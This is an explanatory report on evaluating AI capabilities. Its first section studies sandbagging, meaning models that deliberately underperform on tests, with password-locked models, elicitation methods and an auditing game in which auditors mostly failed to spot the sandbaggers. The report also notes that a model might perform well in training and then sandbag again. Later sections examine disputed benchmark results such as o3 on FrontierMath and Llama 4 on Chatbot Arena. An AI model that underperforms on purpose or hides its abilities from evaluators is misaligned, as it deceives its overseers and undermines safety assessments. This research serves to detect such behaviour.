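*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad sources of sandbagging, a distinction it takes from van der Weij and colleagues. A model may underperform without being told to, because of objectives it picked up in training. Meinke and colleagues reported cases of this in controlled experiments in 2024. Or a developer may suppress the ability on purpose, by instruction or training. Researchers do this to study the problem, but a company could do it to deceive auditors. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares such deception to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

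Ordinary under-elicitation, as in GPT-4 Turbo's low score on CyberSecEval 2, is not strategic. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a stranger case, in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

An evaluator sees the same low score whether a model was built to underperform or was tested with inadequate prompts and tools, but she can rely on better prompts and tools to recover the model's ability only in the second case. If the developer arranged the failure, she also can't rely on its assurance that the model did its best.

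### Signs in the answers

A very low score can sometimes reveal that a model is sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that forensic neuropsychologists use to detect feigned impairment. A person who can't answer multiple-choice questions has to guess, so anyone who scores well below the guessing rate must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. With 200 questions of four options each, guessing gives 25% with a standard error of about 3 points, so a score of 10% is almost impossible without knowledge of the answers.

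Results from Niyigaba and colleagues fit this. When prompted to answer wrongly, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. But GPT-OSS-20B scored about 47% on MMLU under the same kind of prompt, so this check would have missed its underperformance.

Small models told to underperform may favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B mostly did this, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. Such a pattern could be a warning sign whatever the model's accuracy, but an evaluator would need to know how evenly the model spreads its answers when it is trying.

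### Password-locked models as a calibration device

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models the same year to measure how well elicitation methods work.

They start with a strong model and a much weaker one. They train the strong model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate the weaker model's answers when it doesn't. A test with the password then measures the true ability, and a test without it gives the locked score. An elicitation method gets the model but not the password, and the share of hidden ability it recovers is:

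recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a method that raises its score to 50% has recovered 75% of the hidden ability. We can't calculate this share for an ordinary model, because nobody knows what it would score at full ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than 4. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

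Fine-tuning can succeed where prompting fails because it changes the model itself. A locked model has learned to give weak answers unless the prompt contains the password, and a new prompt leaves that rule in place. Training on correct answers without the password counteracts the rule, and a small change is enough because the model already has the knowledge. Training on one subject also unlocked others, in some cases even when each subject had its own password.

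The quality of the examples matters a lot. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from the weaker Llama-7B, the models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their true ability, regardless of the number of examples. The researchers argue that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, because Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

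Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can supply correct examples but someone can recognise a correct answer. The model tries many answers, and training rewards the right ones. This often worked too, but it needs some right answers to reward. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked models were imitating a model that almost never solved a problem. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on correct examples restored ability in models on which reinforcement learning had failed.

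### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used locked models to compare several elicitation methods. According to Jang and colleagues, it found that fine-tuning was generally the most effective, ahead of putting worked examples in the prompt. Newer tests, some on the same models, make this ranking less clear.

Niyigaba and colleagues first tested models that they had only prompted to answer wrongly. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU. A prefill is the opening of the model's reply, which the evaluator writes to commit the model to answering correctly. Noise means small random changes to the model's parameters, which may disrupt the sandbagging before they damage the ability. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The results for noise and training are averages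 of five runs, and training used four correct examples.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 27.3 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 | 20.0 | 51.3 |
| Prefill | 30.8 | 67.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| Noise | 33.0 | 56.5 | 40.7 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 64.9 | 57.1 | 74.5 | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuning (all parameters) | 68.1 | 63.6 | Not reported | 62.4 |

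Fine-tuning helped every model, while prompting was unpredictable. Including five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 46 points, more than any form of fine-tuning did, but lowered Mistral's by 9. An evaluator who tried only that method would have badly underestimated Mistral's ability. Fine-tuning results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for full fine-tuning of Qwen was 19 points, so a single run could easily have suggested that there was little ability to recover.

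These models were following an instruction, which training may override. The models from *The Elicitation Game* were instead trained to underperform. Some are password-locked, and others went through further training, called circuit breaking, that also changes their internal activity when the password is missing. The table gives Niyigaba and colleagues' accuracies for the versions built on Mistral's base and instruction-tuned models.

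| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning (all parameters) | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the two password-locked models, both forms of prompting beat both forms of fine-tuning by a wide margin. The number of examples may explain this apparent contradiction with the earlier work. The benchmarks in this study are all multiple-choice, the kind of test on which Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples. If Niyigaba and colleagues again used only four, ordinary fine-tuning was unlikely to work. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that results depend on how well a model is locked, and that their own models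 were a poor test of prompting because they had made no special effort to make the models resist it.

No method did best on all four models, so an evaluator who wants the highest score needs to try both prompting and training. If fine-tuning on good examples raises the score far above what prompting reached, then prompting had not brought out all of the model's ability. She can conclude little from a smaller gain unless she used enough examples and more than one run.

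### Intervening inside the model

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried to find the parts of a model that change when it sandbags. They recorded the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in a text, while a model answered the same questions honestly and while it sandbagged. They treated heads as linked when their activity varied together. The heads formed densely linked groups, and sandbagging weakened the links within these groups in all four models. Rewording the honest prompt had a much smaller effect.

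They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links in their group, at the last position before the answer. On the full MMLU test of 13,228 questions, this raised the sandbagging Mistral-24B's accuracy by 12 to 18 points, depending on how they measured the links. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered it by about 1 point. Switching off the selected heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 0.25 points.

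Another version trains small adjustments to the selected heads. With four examples, it reached 71.4% on Mistral-24B and 70.3% on Qwen3-32B, slightly above full fine-tuning on both, and its results varied much less between runs. On the two password-locked models it reached about 52%, well above ordinary fine-tuning but no better than the best prompting.

The method requires full access to the model and an honest condition to compare with the sandbagging one. With the password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues used the prefill as a stand-in for the honest condition, which made sense because the prefill already recovered much of the ability. An evaluator would have no such stand-in for a model that resists every prompt.

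### A blind test with human auditors

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors who didn't know could identify them. A red team built five models for a trial game and five for the final one, with two sandbaggers and three benign models in each. A blue team of three or four people then had to tell them apart.

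The two sandbaggers in the final game, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag security exercises. The benign models came from other base models, and two of them had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them. The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging.

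| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because it could win only by giving a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

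Many of the auditors' errors were false alarms. Yew was a copy of the small model the auditors used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. An AI tool that examined transcripts flagged Baobab's 49.9% on GPQA Diamond as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. Prompting was also unreliable. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised benign models' scores as much as those of the sandbagging models.

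Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. Detectors can fail against models trained to defeat them. In the easier trial game, where the red team made little effort, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused no benign model.

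The auditors changed their verdict on Cedar after fine-tuning it. For each task, they trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger Claude model, and its scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been underperforming. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the security exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

The effect of training depended on which task the example came from. Oak hardly improved on the security exercises unless it was trained on one of them, but training Cedar on a GPQA Diamond question raised its score on those exercises by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing requests had worked in some earlier studies, but it recovered no ability in either model.

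Even one-example training couldn't reliably distinguish sandbaggers from honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. False alarms like these are a serious problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag, and training produces a clear gain in 95% of them and in 20% of honest models. About 48 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would show the gain, so only about one in five models that showed it would be a sandbagger.

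Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate on recovering ability. Risk assessors need to know what a model can do, and if training raises its score, the higher score gives them a better estimate, whether the model was sandbagging or merely under-elicited. Detecting sandbagging still matters to anyone who needs to know whether models are deceiving their evaluators.

### Recovered or newly learned

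A higher score after training could also mean that the model has learned something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviour the model could already reach, and creation as expanding the range of behaviour it can reach. The training method alone doesn't show which has happened, because good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own.

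The number of training examples helps show whether a model already had an ability. One solved programming problem can't contain the knowledge needed for hundreds of others, so a large gain on new problems after training on it must come mostly from existing ability. This reasoning fails if the example shows how to pass the whole test. One task in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against a program that always played the same way. After training on one successful game, most models, including benign ones, scored close to 100% because they could repeat the same moves.

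Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the idea into a measure of how much a model absorbs from its training data. A model's loss on an example, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. The measure is:

information absorbed = sum over all examples of (loss just before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

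A model guessing between four options has a loss of 2 bits per question. Suppose two models start there and end at 0.2 bits. The first is locked and switches to its final level after 5 examples, so it absorbs 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final level, so it absorbs about 900 bits. The two models match in accuracy both before and after training, but the first plainly had the ability already.

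Donoway and colleagues develop the measure with theory and toy models, so nobody yet knows how many bits should count as recovery in a real evaluation. They also show that learning the required answer format causes a brief early drop in loss, which an evaluator could mistake for recovered ability.

Locked models allow a direct check, because the score with the password shows how much ability was hidden. The password raised Oak's score on the security exercises by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by 35, about 270% of the password's gain. The extra 22 points were either new learning or ordinary ability that the password didn't bring out. The gain from fine-tuning can therefore greatly overstate how much ability was hidden, even when it correctly shows that some was.

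### From locked models to deployed ones

Fine-tuning may succeed partly because of how researchers build locked models. They usually add the lock at the end, with a short round of training that another short round can undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models trained from the start to be locked. These needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small. A model that came to underperform naturally could be harder to unlock in other ways. The trigger may be much more complicated than a password, and the ability may be further from anything the model normally does.

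Taylor and colleagues also warn that models which underperform for their own reasons might adapt to resist elicitation. But such models could be easier to catch than locked models, which follow a habit their makers trained into them. A model acting on its own goals may have to reason about when and how to fail, and evaluators can look for that reasoning. In the trial game, a sandbagger trained on the outputs of a model instructed to underperform sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, which gives this idea some support. A recovery rate measured on locked models is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on other models, and could be too high or too low.

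Another limit is the supply of correct examples. The experiments mostly use coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where correct answers are easy to obtain. For open-ended research, or for tasks beyond human experts, nobody may be able to write correct examples. In May 2026, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether supervision from a weaker model is enough. It used GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama-3.1-8B to supervise OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had been trained to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. A combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reliably recovered the model's ability. The result depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, according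 to the summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A model that can tell them apart could perform well in training and then return to sandbagging.

Unintended training effects could also make a deployed model sandbag. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might leave the knowledge in place but stop the model from showing it. They think today's models are unlikely to escape basic monitoring without special training, but give no firm assurance. Evaluators who look for sandbagging in a deployed model, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, have no password score to check their methods against. Evaluators with only customer access often can't fine-tune the model or read its internal activity either. They have to rely on prompts and transcripts, the main evidence the auditors used to clear Cedar.

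## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, and could see most of the solutions. In December 2024 it announced that its new model o3 had scored over 25%. Four months later Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and found that it scored about 10%.

Professional mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and almost all of them remain unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The model gets one point if the answer matches the key and none otherwise. The problems are not multiple choice, so lucky guesses are rare.

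### The announcement and the late disclosure

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as announcing that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support on the same day, 20 December, in a new version of the benchmark's paper, but didn't mention OpenAI's access to the problems. In January, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported a complaint that an Epoch AI contractor using the name Meemi had posted on LessWrong, titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meemi objected that the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and handled their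 problems with great care, but many didn't know OpenAI was paying for the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the benchmark came out in November and received only around the time of the o3 announcement.

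In 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 research-level problems, and made two of them public. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI describes how it divided the other 48.

| Problems | What OpenAI could see |
|---|---|
| 250 of the original 300 | Questions and solutions |
| The other 50 | Questions only |
| 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems | Questions and solutions |
| The other 20 | Neither |

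OpenAI agreed only verbally to limits on how it could use this material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had assured Epoch it would not train its models on the material. Some readers of Meemi's post wanted the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, because compliance would be hard to verify and people often train on test data without noticing.

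Besiroglu also mentioned a held-out set that would let Epoch AI verify results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that his team was still developing it. So when OpenAI announced the 25% score, Epoch AI had no finished set of unseen problems to check it on. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI hadn't trained on the benchmark, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it ran its own test.

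### What access could do to a score

Training on the solutions would have the largest effect. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's score came from an early set of 180 problems. On that set, 10% is 18 problems and 25% is 45, so a model that could solve 18 would need to memorise the answers to only 27 others to score 25%. The size of the score therefore doesn't rule out memorisation.

The released o3 scored only about 10% on Epoch AI's test in April, which is some evidence that it had not memorised the answers. The test used 290 problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to about 240 of them, so a model that had memorised many of those solutions should have scored much higher. The result is weaker evidence about the December version of o3, which may have been trained differently.

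OpenAI could also have used the problems without training on them. Several readers of Meemi's post worried that researchers would run many experimental models on the benchmark and keep the one that scored best. A promise not to train on the problems might not rule this out. But picking the top scorer among ten equally able versions would typically add only about 3 points to a true score of 10%, so luck can't explain much of a 15-point gap.

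Repeated testing can have a larger effect if the versions differ in ability. In that case, the developer can use the benchmark to find better training methods, and part of the resulting gain is real. Comparisons with other companies could still be unfair, because OpenAI's access was exclusive.

A held-out set can help detect memorisation. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on equally hard ones the developer hasn't seen, a leak is a likely explanation. The 50 held-out problems are enough to reveal only a big leak. If a model scored 30% on the 240 accessible problems and 10% on the 50 held-out ones, the difference would be about four standard errors. A 5-point difference would be only about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

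The 50 problems also give weaker protection than the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. OpenAI has the questions for the 50, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, but it has neither the questions nor the solutions for the 20. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five that were held out. It solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI could see. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, although eight problems are too few to prove much.

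### Four possible causes of the gap

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference, which would have a standard error of about 3.7 points if the two results were independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test and used a different method. It suggests that the gap may exist because OpenAI used more computing power, a better harness or a different set of problems. A change in the model itself could also explain the gap.

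| Possible cause | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | "Aggressive" settings, amount not given | A fixed token budget | OpenAI disclosed the high setting but not its effect |
| Harness | Not described | A Python tool and one final answer | Epoch AI's conjecture |
| Problem set | Probably 180 problems | 290 problems | The sets differed, but the effect is unknown |
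| Model | Unreleased o3 | Released o3 | OpenAI confirmed a difference but not its effect |

Extra computing power can raise a score by letting a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and submit its most common answer. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 12 of 60 attempts, and its 48 wrong answers are nearly all different. A single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but a vote among the 60 picks the right answer. Voting works especially well on FrontierMath because wrong answers to such problems rarely match. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it used voting.

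Later results show how much single runs can miss. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reported that the best single run on the main benchmark scored 29%, while at least one model had solved 57% of the problems at some point. The second figure combines many models and counts any success, so no real system could have scored 57% at the time without knowing which answers to submit.

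Epoch AI's token budget may also have lowered o3's score. Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold, to a million tokens, in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. In April 2025, o3 therefore probably had about 100,000 tokens per problem. Nobody has published how often o3 reached the limit.

The problem set can explain the whole gap only under extreme assumptions. Suppose that all 180 early problems were among the later 290 and that the released o3 could still solve 45 of them. Even if it failed all of the other 110, it would score 45/290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI left ten public problems out of its test. If those ten had all been among the 45, the score would fall to 12%. That is close to the measured result, but it requires two unlikely assumptions to both hold.

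Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released o3 for speed. A faster model may reason less before it answers, so the two explanations for the lower score, a different model and less computing power, could partly overlap. BusinessGhana likewise treats the 25% as a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one customers received.

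Epoch AI could isolate the effect of the problem set by publishing o3's score on the 180 early problems alone. OpenAI could run the released model at the December settings to separate the model's effect from the effects of the harness and computing power. Without such tests, nobody can say how many of the 15 points each cause contributed.

OpenAI's score of over 25% is compatible with the score of about 10%, because OpenAI tested a different model with more computing power. Chen also mentioned the high setting in the same sentence as the score. His comparison was more misleading, because he set an expensive run of an unreleased model against scores of under 2% for models that people could already use. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) describes the result as worse than OpenAI had originally stated, which is fair to say of the product but not of the December test. The 10% score was the better guide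 for customers, while the 25% score remains an unverified claim about what OpenAI could achieve internally.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Both tests used a version of FrontierMath that contained many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final count was higher. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

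| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes how the review began. OpenAI noticed during its own tests that the benchmark had more errors than expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them.

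Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Errors usually lower a score because they cause the grading program to reject correct answers. In one public problem, for example, the printed question differed from the one its author intended, so several models' correct answers to the printed question didn't match the key.

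The review method may also partly explain the direction of the correction. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 flagged problems mainly where their own answers differed from the key, they would tend to find errors that lowered models' scores and miss wrong keys that matched the models' mistakes. The mathematicians' checks protect against false alarms but not against errors that nobody flagged.

Both of o3's scores were therefore probably too low. The errors could help explain the gap between the scores only if they were much more common among the problems Epoch AI added after the first 180.

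They also change the meaning of the 57% figure from October 2025, which Epoch AI had used to estimate how much of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the time. The review later left 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged. These are not necessarily the same problems the models solved, since models could be marked correct on some flawed problems. But errors in the answer key may explain much of what looked like a limit on the models' ability.

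Wrong answer keys also make it possible to test for a leak, because a model that memorised the solutions will often match a wrong key, which a model working out its own answers will rarely do. Epoch AI could check its saved runs for answers that matched a key that was later changed. Some matches would occur without a leak, since a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author, but a large number would be hard to explain unless the model had access to the key.

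### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4

In its September 2026 launch table, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear who ran the test. According to a note under the table, the GPT evaluations took place in OpenAI's research environment or through its API. If the test took place in the research environment, OpenAI ran it, but either OpenAI or Epoch AI could have run it through the API.

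Astra's score of 97.6% probably covers the whole private set, including the held-out problems. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, which leaves 41, and 40 out of 41 is 97.6%. If OpenAI still had no access to the held-out problems, it couldn't have run the full test without Epoch AI's help. This inference isn't conclusive because it rests on one percentage and an access arrangement described in 2025.

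If the inference is right, leaked solutions can't explain the score. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems in June, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 of 13 held-out problems, or 92%.

The table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours models with more settings. Each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI's table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, while QbitAI lists it at 90.2%, a difference of one problem.

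Epoch AI has independently supported the broader claim that Astra can solve these problems. QbitAI reports that Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to show which of the best models is stronger. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own.

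Epoch AI's next benchmark uses questions that nobody had answered, so no developer could have had access to the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* selects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Five models each had a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

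### Whether developers overstate their scores in general

The o3 case could be unusual. Epoch AI checked how often developers' scores are too high by comparing published scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
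|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The data rule out gaps like the one for o3 but are weaker evidence against small ones. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Among the other seven, six published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the published scores average 1.1 points higher across all seven. If published scores were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

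Epoch AI's test is also less sensitive than it could be, because both scores come from the same questions and could be compared question by question, as Miller recommends. That comparison might show that a difference such as Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8 points is real, but it would require the developers' individual answers.

Epoch AI found a larger discrepancy for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the table omits because Epoch AI included only one model per developer. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% across 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but can't identify which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

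Developers can overstate a model's score, but an outside evaluator's score can also be too low if the test fails to elicit what the model can do. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, which has pushed some weak models well below the 25% that guessing would earn. Yi-34B-Chat, for instance, averaged 15%. Nobody has shown that formatting explains Claude's result.

A larger comparison found an even smaller average gap. *How We Built This*, a methodology page for a study called *Close, But How Close?*, describes a search through thousands of scores for cases where a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. As of March 2026, developers' scores were typically about 0.2 points higher. The page lists no authors, which makes it harder to judge how much to trust the work. Language models did much of the matching, only 15 benchmarks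 had enough data, and the project's own audit found 27 problems with its methods.

An average difference of 0.2 points can also hide large differences in both directions. The project discarded pairs in which the model or benchmark differed, and separated out extreme differences in case they came from data-entry errors. The first rule would probably have excluded the o3 case, since both the model and the set of problems changed. The comparison therefore supports the claim that developers rarely misreport results under similar conditions more strongly than the claim that advertised scores predict what customers will get.

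Neither comparison can detect training on test items. If a model has memorised answers to GPQA Diamond, its score will be too high whether the developer or Epoch AI runs the test, so the two results will agree. A comparison of matched models also can't detect when a developer submits one version for testing and releases another, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena.

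## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from anonymous models. The rating belonged to an experimental version that had ranked second, while the version people could download ranked 32nd. Readers could easily mistake the experimental version's score for the released model's, as they could with the announced and released versions of o3, but the same site rated both versions of Maverick.

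### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at UC Berkeley, and a company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a comparison, or battle, works. A visitor writes a prompt and reads two answers, labelled Model A and Model B, from models that the site picks. She can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't sway her.

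A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model one rating, chosen so that the differences between ratings best fit the recorded votes. On the scale used in chess:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

If model A leads model B by 10 points, A wins 51.4% of the time, and if it leads by 100 points, A wins 64%. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method places A above C.

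*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance, chains of battles link all the models, and the kinds of prompts stay the same over time.

Even when these conditions hold, the rating predicts which answer visitors will prefer, which reflects capability only to the extent that they notice it. A visitor who asks for a proof that she can't check may choose the answer that looks more thorough. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. The rating also depends on what visitors ask. According to Singh and colleagues, visitors are disproportionately software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

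The evidence on how well votes track quality is mixed. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the site's founding paper, reports good agreement between the public's votes and expert raters' votes. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in the question, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, so Surge's figure would make the votes no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, although votes may have become less reliable as the models' answers became more alike.

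### The two versions of Maverick

In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The wording was accurate, but the rating appeared in a sentence about how much performance Maverick offers for its cost, and customers couldn't get the version that was rated.

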